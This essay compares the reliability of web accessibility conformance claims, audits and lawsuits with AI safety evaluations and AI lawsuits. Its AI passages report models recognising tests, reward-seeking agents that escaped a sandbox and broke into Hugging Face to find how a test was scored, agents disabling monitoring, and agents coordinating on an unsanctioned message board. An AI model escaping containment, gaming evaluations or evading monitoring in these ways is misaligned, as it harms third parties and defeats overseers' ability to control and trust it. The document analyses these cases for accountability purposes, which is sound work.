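A test can mislead because it omits part of what matters, because it is out of date, or because someone has aimed at the score instead of the purpose. An incomplete test needs additions, an outdated one needs replacing, and a tester who suspects gaming needs to check in a way the other side can't predict. pawn002 suspects that AI benchmarks produce false passes much as the contrast rule does. There are recent examples of each kind of failure.

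**Incomplete tests.** Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. A model that has learned more facts gives more true answers, so its "honesty" score rises even if it is just as willing to lie. MASK, which xAI later used for its limit on lying, tries to separate the two by asking neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate in these tests, but not more honest.

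A developer could therefore report better safety scores after every upgrade without having done any safety work. Such scores can still have value, since a more capable model may be better at following a safety rule. But the developer needs to show that the improvement is more than a side effect of greater ability. MASK is incomplete too, because a model that doesn't lie under this sort of pressure may still mislead people in other ways.

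**Outdated and faulty tests.** SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI helped vet the tasks in 2024 and has used the results as one sign of how well its models can work on their own. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

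Remembered answers make a model look more capable than it is, and correct answers marked wrong make it look less capable. If a developer uses the score to decide whether a model is dangerous, the second fault is worse because it can make a powerful model look safe.

W3C can publish its keyboard criterion because the only way to meet it is to make the site work with a keyboard. But an AI model that has memorised a published test can pass without having the skill being tested. AI evaluators therefore have a reason for secrecy that accessibility testers don't, and readers may have to trust a result without seeing the questions. Evaluators also have to replace tests much more often than W3C replaces its criteria, which makes it harder to compare models from different years.

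**Models that recognise a test.** A developer can tune a model to do well on a benchmark, much as Matuzović tuned his page. But an AI model can also respond to the test itself. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Models can also take account of how they are scored, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did.

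A model may notice that a test scenario is artificial and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. But when a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, evaluators can't tell from that behaviour whether it will keep behaving well afterwards.

### Why a web page can't do this

Matuzović's page has the same barriers for Lighthouse's developers as for a blind customer. It scores well because Lighthouse doesn't test for certain faults, not because the page detects the tool. A dishonest developer could write a script that detects a testing tool and shows it a version of the page with fewer faults, but that would have to be deliberate, and an investigator who found the script would have good evidence of deceit.

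During training, a model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and there is no script to find. Trying the product directly, the obvious remedy for a web page, is also less reliable for a model. Someone who tries to create an account on the booking site is doing what a customer does, so the result applies to customers. But giving a model an invented chance to misbehave is still a test, and the model may be able to tell.

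Developers offer several kinds of evidence in reply. They make tests look more like ordinary work, for example by basing them on real requests. They also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its researchers associated with recognising a test, then ran the tests again. The model behaved worse in some of those runs, which suggests that the ordinary results had made it look somewhat better than it was. The experiment also shows that developers can look for this error and publish what they find.

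Monitoring everyday use, as OpenAI did with the coding models its staff used, avoids part of the problem because the model is doing real work. But a rare failure may not appear even in several months of monitoring.

With this evidence, a developer could reasonably claim that a model behaved well in tests it showed no sign of recognising and during a stated period of monitored use. If the developer says only "Our model passed its safety evaluations", a reader can't tell whether the model would have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing it.

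## Lawsuits over false or broken claims

Readers who can't check a claim may still trust it if a company that lies is likely to end up in court, and the case for disclosure depends on this. Accessibility is a weaker test of this than it looks. Americans bring thousands of lawsuits over websites every year, but disabled people usually sue because a website doesn't work, and only occasionally because a company promised accessibility and failed to deliver it.

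### Suing over the barrier

Suppose the booking company leaves its mouse-only sign-up button in place, and a customer who uses only a keyboard sues under the ADA. She has to show that she has a disability, that the law covers the business, and that the button denied her equal access. She doesn't have to show that the company claimed to conform to WCAG, so a false claim in its accessibility statement adds little to her case. If the statement instead admits the fault, her lawyer can use the admission to show that the company knew about it.

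A private person who sues a business under the ADA can win legal fees and an order to remove the barrier, but not damages. State laws can allow damages, and California's sets a minimum of $4,000 per offence.

In *Robles v. Domino's*, a blind man sued the pizza chain in 2016 because he couldn't order through its website or app with a screen reader. Domino's replied that the Justice Department had never told private businesses which technical standard to meet, and a trial judge dismissed the case partly for that reason. The federal appeals court for the western states revived it in 2019. It held that the ADA covered the website and app because customers used them to buy from physical restaurants, and that Domino's had long had notice of its duty to serve disabled customers. Robles wanted a judge to order compliance with WCAG as the remedy, though he did not argue that failing WCAG was itself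 illegal. The appeals court agreed that a judge could order this.

Domino's also pointed to a telephone line for customers who couldn't use the site. Robles had called it and given up after more than 45 minutes on hold. In 2021 the trial court ordered the company to bring its website up to WCAG 2.0 and pay him $4,000, and they settled the following year. When an accessibility statement offers a phone number as a workaround, its usefulness therefore depends on how well the line is staffed.

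*Gil v. Winn-Dixie* took five years and produced no binding answer on whether the ADA covers a website like Winn-Dixie's. Juan Carlos Gil, a blind customer of the Florida supermarket chain, wanted to refill prescriptions and load coupons online. He won at trial in 2017, and the judge ordered the company to make the site accessible, which Winn-Dixie estimated would cost about $250,000. In April 2021, two of three appeals judges reversed the decision. They held that a website is not a "place of public accommodation" under the ADA, and that this one had not shut Gil out of the stores, where he could still collect his prescriptions. In December, the same court withdrew its opinion because the trial judge's order had expired, leaving nothing to decide.

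In *Murphy v. Eyebobs* (2021), Anthony Hammond Murphy, who is blind, sued Eyebobs, a glasses seller that was using accessiBe's overlay. His complaint is still an access complaint, alleging that the site was inaccessible. Karl Groves, the consultant who had criticised Oracle's accessibility report, served as an expert witness. Equal Entry's *The Infamous Eyebobs Web Accessibility Lawsuit* reports that he looked at 50 websites with the overlay and found them neither better nor worse than others. That result doesn't suggest the overlay was doing great harm, but it badly undermines a promise of conformance, because nearly all websites fail to conform.

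Eyebobs agreed to settle after eight months. Level Access reports that the proposed terms required the company to set up an extensive accessibility programme, report on its progress and pay $16,000 in legal fees. The fees would have bought more than 32 years of the overlay at accessiBe's advertised price of $490 a year. Equal Entry notes that the settlement placed many specific duties on a relatively small company. No court decided whether the overlay had failed, but Eyebobs still had to do the work that the overlay was supposed to make unnecessary.

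### Counting the suits

The most careful count, by Launey and Vu (2026) of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, covers only federal courts. It recorded 3,117 website accessibility suits in 2025, up 27% from 2,452 in 2024. That rise didn't fully reverse the falls of 14% and 13% in the two previous years, although Launey and Vu say it almost exactly makes up for them. The two falls would take 100 suits to about 75, and a 27% rise would bring 75 back only to about 95.

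UsableNet, a company that sells accessibility services, also counts suits filed in state courts and gets a higher total. ADA Compliance Pros' *Accessibility Laws* found that UsableNet reported both 4,928 and "more than 5,000" suits for the same year in different documents. Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) cites UsableNet's projection of more than 6,000 suits in 2026, which would be a record.

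Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) think federal judges in New York have become stricter about standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, and that plaintiffs are filing in state court instead. A drop in federal lawsuits in New York therefore may not mean that people there are suing less often.

About 96% of the top million home pages failed WebAIM's automated test in 2026. Even 6,000 suits that year, each against a different failing site, would reach only about 0.6% of them. The risk is higher for an American shop, because many of the failing sites are foreign and beyond the reach of American law. Many owners could still rationally wait to see whether anyone sues.

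Buying an overlay does not guarantee that a company will avoid a lawsuit. The monthly figures in UsableNet's *2025 Year End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* add up to 1,416 suits against companies that were using widgets, a category that includes overlays, or about 29% of the 4,928 total. UsableNet concludes that widgets do not reduce legal risk, but testing this requires knowing what share of comparable businesses use them. If 40% of likely targets had a widget, for example, the 29% figure would mean that widget users were sued at a lower rate than other companies.

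### Do mass filings fix websites?

A few law firms file suits in bulk. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* names three, which have brought more than 3,000, 2,700 and 2,600 suits in federal court. One plaintiff filed eight suits on a single day in January 2026. Barclay Damon, which writes these alerts for businesses, complains in a second alert with the same title (2026) that serial plaintiffs mostly sue small businesses.

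When most websites have barriers, a blind person who tries 28 online shops may well find 28 that deserve a complaint, so filing many similar suits isn't evidence that they are false. Equidox argues that private suits fill a gap when the government doesn't enforce the law consistently. Britain has inspectors for public-sector websites, but the United States has no equivalent for private ones, so a lawsuit may be the only thing that makes a shop look at its checkout page.

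The critics' best point is that a lawsuit may not get the website fixed. A small business may find it cheaper to pay a few thousand dollars than to fight, and a plaintiff's lawyer who has been paid has little reason to go back and test the site. UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) lists 444 suits in March 2026, 135 of them (30%) against companies that had already faced one. If the first suit had led to a lasting repair, a second would be harder to justify. But some of these companies own several websites, others may have repaired a site and then broken it in a redesign, and lawyers may prefer defendants who have settled before.

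The case against Fashion Nova, a clothing company, shows that a large settlement can leave the same doubt. A blind customer sued over its website, and after five years the company agreed to pay $5.15 million. According to *5.15 Million Dollar Settlement in California Web Accessibility Class Action* (2025), people who had tried to use the site in California could claim up to $4,000 each, and the lawyers' pay came out of the same fund. The Justice Department later urged the judge to reject the deal, arguing that the lawyers would be paid very well while class members outside California would get little except a vague and weakly enforceable promise to improve the site. It also objected that the website set up to tell blind people about the settlement was inaccessible.

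The Domino's and Eyebobs cases show that a suit can force a company to do real accessibility work. The evidence that suits improve websites in general is much weaker. Despite thousands of suits a year, the share of top home pages failing WebAIM's test fell by only about two percentage points between 2019 and 2026. That sample, however, includes many sites that Americans cannot sue. A much better study would test websites before and after their owners settled and compare them with similar sites that nobody had sued.

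Whichever side is right, access suits do little to correct false claims. They pressure owners to fix their sites, which may make an old claim true. But an honest owner of a faulty website is just as exposed to a suit as a dishonest one, and may be easier to sue because plaintiffs can use its list of known failures to find problems.

### A promise to California's parks department

*Bashin v. Conduent* was a lawsuit over the promise of accessibility itself. California's Department of Parks and Recreation awarded Conduent a $66 million contract to design, launch and maintain a website for booking campsites, cabins and tours in the state's parks. The contract required the site to be accessible. ReserveCalifornia.com opened on 1 August 2017, and Bryan Bashin, a blind man who loves camping, repeatedly tried to use it with a screen reader and failed.

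Bashin could have brought an ordinary access suit. Instead he looked into what the contractor had told the department, and found evidence that the contractor had promised accessibility several times. He took the evidence to state officials, who left him to pursue the case.

He could do so because of the California False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly use false statements to get money from the government. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. If the state leaves the case to that person, the share is between 25% and 50%, which gives people a considerable incentive to investigate. Bashin alleged that Conduent knowingly made false statements that mattered to the department's decisions to pay its monthly invoices. He also claimed that Conduent and its subcontractor, US eDirect, had interfered with his access to a government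 service.

Conduent asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Brad Seligman refused on 5 November 2019, in one of the few American rulings on a false claims suit about accessibility. He held that the complaint gave enough detail to support an allegation of knowing fraud. The ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether Bashin was right. A second attempt to end the case early also failed, and the two sides exchanged evidence, argued over whether a trial was needed and went to mediation.

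The parties settled in October 2023, and the court approved the agreement the next month. No court found that anyone had lied. The defendants paid $2 million in damages and legal fees, about 3% of the contract's value. US eDirect also paid for an audit by a national expert and agreed to repair the inaccessible features under the department's direction, so the settlement was worth more than $2 million in total.

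A vendor that never tests its product can truthfully say in its accessibility conformance report that it knows of no defects. But the False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. A contractor therefore can't protect itself by refusing to test, although a plaintiff still has to prove more than carelessness.

The suit also depended on a government paying for the website. If a private campsite chain had bought the same software on the same promises, Bashin could have sued over the accessibility barrier but not over the lie about it. AI developers sell to governments too, and one that won a state contract by lying about its safeguards could in principle face a similar suit. A statement in a system card that no government buyer relied on probably wouldn't support one.

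### When the customer was misled

Businesses that bought overlays have started to sue the vendors. Tribeca Skin Center, a dermatology practice in New York, bought a year of accessiBe's overlay for $490 in August 2022 and renewed it a year later. In January 2024 the practice was sued over the accessibility of its website. That June it filed a proposed class action against accessiBe on behalf of itself and other customers.

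Tribeca Skin Center's *Class Action Complaint* alleges that accessiBe made false statements in its advertising, direct marketing, and standard letters and contract. A class action makes sense because few businesses would sue alone in federal court over a $490 subscription.

In 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled on a preliminary motion in the case. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around*, a newsletter commentary, reports that the judge took notice of accessiBe's settlement with the FTC but gave it no weight in the ruling. The commentary predicts that the settlement will become crucial if the case continues, because it bears on whether accessiBe was grossly negligent or guilty of wilful misconduct. New York courts generally won't let a company use its contract to escape liability for either. The commentary also questions whether the case will get that far, since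 hearings could make damaging internal evidence public.

BloomsyBox, an online flower seller, has made similar allegations against another vendor, UserWay, which now belongs to Level Access. Buyers often learn that they were misled only after a disabled customer finds the fault and sues them. The shop pays, then tries to recover its money from the vendor whose claim it believed. Each step takes time and a willing plaintiff, and if the shop decides that $490 isn't worth suing over, the vendor's claim stays published.

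### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first big lawsuits over AI safety followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to the company's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks so that it could measure their full ability. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

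The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to gain more powerful permissions. They then moved through the company's research computers to one that could connect to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and another previously unknown flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

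Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, having recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. California says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's account unless OpenAI means its own customers.

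KQED says SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or involve catastrophic harm, and KQED says it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower than that, because it belongs to a separate category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count under that category if it happens during a test designed to elicit it. A test of hacking ability isn't obviously such a test, so a regulator could have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident, if it could also show deception and the increased risk.

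### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while knowingly testing them without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

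OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures use the same definition, the public knew of about a third. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

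The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the state's opening allegations mention SB 53. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a guide for compliance staff, also describes the suit as an unfair competition case rather than one under an AI statute. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices can cover breaches of other laws.

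The older law is a good place to start. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes it as deliberately broad, covering new forms of deception as well as familiar ones. To prove deception, the state must generally show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. It doesn't have to prove intent, and the statements needn't concern deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Suing under the older law also avoids SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the argument over which of OpenAI's frameworks the company must obey.

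Like Robles's suit, the nuisance claim does not require a false statement, or any published statement about the defendant's standards. The state has to prove that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public. OpenAI could answer that the agents harmed one company and that the attack is over. California will presumably point to the other incidents it alleges, including break-ins to a foreign government's health database and to OpenAI's own systems, and argue that anyone with an internet connection is exposed to the next one.

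California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The state could instead count misleading statements, or the customers who received them, and reach a very different sum. It is also asking that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

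OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports Pusateri's statement that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. Pusateri also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office, which the state denies.

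He has a point about other developers. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the other developers' silence didn't mean they had none. But most of his answer concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, while the central allegation is that its earlier assurances were misleading. The allegations are still unproved, and a court will have to compare those assurances with what OpenAI knew when it made them.

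### Four nonprofits ask for a freeze

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop all development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after they sued that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

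The groups also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. California says that OpenAI's assurances were false, but Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases its case on developers' warnings that the nonprofits believe are true. It says of the companies' warnings of catastrophe that "Defendants are not wrong." The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

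These warnings are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but weaker evidence that building the models is illegal, since people may lawfully do many risky things if they take enough care. The groups therefore also allege that the developers have no realistic plan for preventing harm. That claim is about how well the safeguards work, and the developers will have most of the evidence.

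Unlike California, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that a group can qualify by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. A nonprofit that moved staff from other work to deal with AI risks might meet that test, but the developers would probably contest it.

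If the groups won, the result would be far more drastic than a corrected safety claim. A judge who thought a developer had broken a promise could order it to keep the promise, but may want clearer instruction from lawmakers before freezing an industry. In SB 53, California's lawmakers chose to require disclosure and leave development legal.

### What a plaintiff can find out

| Suit | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Who can see the evidence |
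|---|---|---|---|
| Access suit under the ADA | A disabled person affected by the barrier, or the Justice Department | The barrier denied equal access | Anyone who tries the website |
| California False Claims Act | The government that paid, or a private person acting for it | A knowingly false statement that mattered to the payment | Any user can find the barrier, but the promises are in the contractor's and buyer's files |
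| Customer against an overlay vendor | A business that bought the overlay | The vendor misled it or broke the contract, and it lost money | Anyone can test the website, but the vendor holds its own test results |
| *California v. OpenAI* | The Attorney General | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice, or harm to a public right | Mostly OpenAI, and the state as far as its subpoenas succeed |
| Nonprofits against five developers | Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Mostly the developers |

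Bashin needed only a screen reader to discover that the parks website didn't work, and then had good reason to look for a broken promise. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found the 80 incidents that way. Hugging Face noticed one because it was the victim, and California learned the total through a legally binding request. A private plaintiff can also demand documents, but usually only after writing a complaint that can survive a motion to dismiss, which is hard to do when nobody outside the company has seen the tests.

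This makes plaintiffs depend on what developers choose to publish. Boone reports that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that the company should publish less. A website owner's list of known failures can also become a plaintiff's exhibit, but an owner who deletes the list can still be sued because blind visitors will encounter the barriers anyway. If a developer doesn't disclose that agents escaped its sandbox, outsiders may never find out unless an employee tells them or the agents reach someone else's computer.

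Lawsuits are also slow. More than six years passed between the launch of California's parks website and the settlement over it, though the site's barriers stayed the same for much of that time. AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that California sued over the July attack. If the suit lasts as long as Bashin's did, it will end in about 2032, when the models that broke into Hugging Face will be long out of date. A ruling that OpenAI misled the public about those models would still warn other developers, but only an order covering OpenAI's future tests could protect anyone from the models it is building by then.

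## Independent checking and who controls it

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has met a barrier or suffered an attack, and it can take years to establish what the company knew. An outside auditor can look for faults before anyone is harmed. Accessibility has long had such auditors, and researchers have measured how often they are right.

### How often do expert auditors agree?

Some WCAG criteria need human judgement. As a rough test, the drafters of version 2.0 considered such a criterion clear enough if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would reach the same conclusion. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?*, asked 25 experienced evaluators to audit four web pages that differed in layout, complexity and accessibility. Agreement averaged 70–75% and almost never reached 80%, and the error rate was about 29%.

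*Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* reports a related experiment with 22 experts and 27 non-experts, in which about half of the criteria fell short of the 80% target. The experts missed 32% of the true problems and had a false-positive rate of 20%. The non-experts missed 49% and had a false-positive rate of 42%. All these figures depend on the researchers' own list of which problems were real, so they are less exact than they look.

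Agreement between evaluators is also a poor sign of accuracy. In the 2012 study, trained novices agreed with one another about as much as the experts did, but their results were 6–13% less valid.

Experts seem to overlook the same problems, which would limit how much a second auditor helps. If two experts each missed 32% of the problems, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only about 10%. But Brajnik and colleagues found that even the best combination, two experienced people working separately, missed at least 24%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

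In a blog post about the 2012 results, Brajnik and colleagues denied that 70% agreement was a "deal breaker", and wondered whether letting evaluators talk to each other would raise it. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) tried this with 20 novices in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*. Each novice audited a page alone, then met a randomly chosen partner and agreed a joint result. The pairs found 8% more of the true problems than individuals did, but still missed 35%. When the researchers had earlier combined the lists of two novices who never spoke, the pair missed only 22%. (That is slightly better than the figure for experienced pairs, so the two studies probably calculated it differently.) The participants were different, but it seems likely that some of them talked each other out of real problems. An organisation that pays for two auditors should probably collect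 both lists before they meet.

In Germany's BITV-Test, two evaluators separately score a page on 50 checkpoints and then settle their differences. Supporters of the test say this makes the results more accurate, but Brajnik and colleagues found that these supporters had offered no evidence for the claim.

An auditor with these error rates is much better at showing that a site fails than at showing that it conforms, because one confirmed failure disproves a conformance claim, but an expert who finds no failures may have missed some.

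### Choosing which pages to test

Auditors also have to decide where to look. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026) gives them a procedure with five steps:

1. **Define the scope.** The auditor and whoever commissioned the audit agree on the product, the WCAG level, and the browsers and assistive technologies it should work with.
2. **Explore the product.** The auditor lists its common pages, essential functions, types of page and underlying technologies.
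3. **Choose the sample.** The auditor picks pages that cover everything on those lists, then adds random pages equal to 10% of that number. If a chosen page is part of a process, such as a purchase, the other pages in the process go in too.
4. **Test.** The auditor checks every page in the sample, then compares the random pages with the hand-picked ones.
5. **Report.** The auditor documents each step and gives at least one example of every criterion the product failed.

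An auditor who hand-picked 80 pages would add eight random ones. If the random pages show a kind of content or a fault that the other 80 did not, the auditor enlarges the sample. The random pages are therefore used to check the auditor's choices, not to estimate how many pages fail.

Eight random pages are a weak check. If 5% of the remaining pages share a fault that none of the 80 has, the eight would miss it about 66% of the time. *Optimising the website accessibility conformance evaluation methodology* (Hambley, Yesilada and colleagues, 2022) objected that hand-picking pages under the earlier version of the method could bias the sample. It proposed measuring how well a sample covers the site, and taking account of how complex, popular and recent its pages are. A follow-up paper, *Optimising web accessibility evaluation* (Hambley, Yesilada and colleagues, 2025), still found that the usual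 ways of selecting pages were unsystematic.

One of the preferred sources for a list of pages is the site's server logs, which record the pages people visit. Only the site's owner has these logs, so even an independent auditor needs the cooperation of the organisation under audit to get the best sample.

W3C doesn't let an owner claim conformance for a whole website based on a sample of its pages. If every page in the sample passes, the owner can instead publish an "evaluation statement" that gives the date, scope and level tested, and must commit to keeping it accurate. A customer who reads "evaluated at Level AA" could easily mistake it for a conformance claim.

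### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose 5% of a site's pages fail, and an auditor picks 20 at random. Each page has a 95% chance of passing, so the chance that the audit finds no failures is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The auditor would need to check 59 random pages to bring that chance below 5%.

This assumes the auditor notices the fault on every failing page. If each failing page has one fault and the auditor misses 32% of faults, as the experts did, the chance of a clean report on 20 pages rises to about 50%.

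AI evaluators often face the same calculation in reverse. They run a test many times, see no failures, and want to know how high the true failure rate could be. If a model failed 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A million similar requests could still produce up to about 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

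The 0.3% limit depends on two assumptions, and AI tests often break both. The first is that the trials are independent. An evaluator might write 50 dangerous requests and reword each one 20 times. If a model that refuses one wording always refuses the other 19, the evaluator has effectively run 50 trials instead of 1,000, and the limit rises to about 5.8%.

The other assumption is that the trials represent real use. A criminal does not draw requests at random, and can reuse or share one that works. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In either case, the failure rate in the test could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what happens after release.

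More trials of the same kind would not fix this. An evaluator would do better to read the logs of how staff use the model, examine the safeguards, or ask the engineers what worries them. Only the developer can give the access needed for any of these.

### Libraries that pay for the tests

American university libraries commission audits themselves instead of relying on vendors to do it. The Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of universities, began paying for outside tests of library databases in 2017. Other library groups joined in 2019 and 2021, and the programme became the Library Accessibility Alliance.

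Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Testing* describes a programme in which member libraries recommend products for accessibility testing. The programme favours products that most of them own or are considering buying. It usually sends two vendors' products a month to Deque, the company behind axe-core, or to a consultancy at Michigan State University. The testers receive a list of library users' tasks, such as searching, filtering the results and opening an article. The vendor gets the report free, can discuss it with the testers, and may write a response. The Alliance publishes the report and any response.

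The vendor therefore can't choose the tester, set the scope or keep a bad result secret. Testing by task is also likely to catch the worst barriers. If a test of the booking software included the task "create an account", the tester would reach the mouse-only button within minutes.

The tests are deliberately incomplete, since the testers work for a fixed number of hours and look for only some of the barriers. When Mishra and colleagues used the Alliance's reports to evaluate their AI agents, they treated a reported failure as real but a criterion missing from a report as only an "inferred" pass, because the testers might never have checked it on that page. A librarian in a hurry may assume that a missing criterion was tested and passed.

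The programme is also slow. Wichita State University, whose databases Willis and O'Reilly tested, had about 77 vendors. At two a month, the Alliance would need more than three years to test them all, and many would have redesigned their products before it finished.

Some evidence suggests that vendors respond to independent tests. One librarian told Tucker and colleagues that a vendor had promised a new conformance report after an Alliance test. When the report came, the librarian compared it with the product and saw improvement in the areas that had not been working. Nearly all the librarians interviewed for the study mentioned the Alliance when asked what would make their work easier.

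Buyers can also press vendors to improve. UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing* describes how the University of Washington tries each product with a keyboard, scores the vendor's report and looks for an Alliance test. Products that do badly get a fuller evaluation, and the library may decline to renew them. The University of Tennessee asks each vendor to help complete a "roadmap" of problems and planned repairs. According to Gould (2026), in *Accessibility and Licensing*, 71% of roadmaps requested over four years were completed, and 77% showed improvements since the previous one. These figures are encouraging, but they come from slides that don't give the number of products, and the vendors helped write the roadmaps.

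A tester paid by the buyer may still have its own products to sell. Deque, for example, sells automated testing, which Roselli accused it of overselling. This is a much smaller problem than dependence on the vendor, because Deque gains nothing by finding a particular database accessible.

### When the vendor hires the auditor

In most outside accessibility audits, unlike the Alliance's, the vendor picks the auditing firm, pays it and decides what happens to the report. The result can therefore favour the vendor even if the auditor is honest.

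Suppose the booking company hires a reputable firm and gives its testers a ready-made account so they can start at once. They test everything a logged-in customer can do and find very little wrong, but they never see the sign-up form. Under W3C's method, they should have tested it, since an auditor may not leave out parts of a product and signing up is plainly an essential function. However, W3C also expects outside auditors to rely partly on the owner for information about the product.

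The product's owner can also influence the audit method. W3C calls whoever orders an audit the "evaluation commissioner", and this may well be the owner. The commissioner helps choose the browsers and assistive technologies for the test, and usually decides how much of the documentation stays confidential. A vendor could commission two audits and publish only the more favorable one without breaking any of W3C's rules.

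An auditor who wants to work for the same client next year has a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and the experts' disagreements show that many accessibility judgements are close. Some firms sell repairs too, which may tempt them to report too many problems. None of these studies measures how much either incentive affects the results. Auditors also have reputations to protect, and a buyer who knows a firm's record may trust its findings more.

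It can make sense for vendors to pay for audits. Somebody has to, and a vendor that pays for an honest audit may fix its product sooner. The risk arises when the vendor that pays also controls the choice of auditor, the scope and the report. The Alliance took all three away from vendors by paying for the audits itself, but a rule could take some of them away and still require the vendor to pay.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

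AI developers used to give outside evaluators little more than early access to a model, often for a short time. Two developers then went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had received access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company.

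METR's August investigation is an example of what this kind of access can reveal. It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, which no one could have learned by questioning the finished model.

The terms differ, and the EU's Code of Practice adds two more arrangements:

| Arrangement | Access | Who chooses the evaluator | Publication and redaction |
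|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six people | Anthropic | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each one | OpenAI | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| EU Code, evaluation before release | Enough for a proper evaluation | The developer | Available reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary |
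| EU Code, research after release | Free access to the model for some outside researchers | The developer, using published criteria | The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days |
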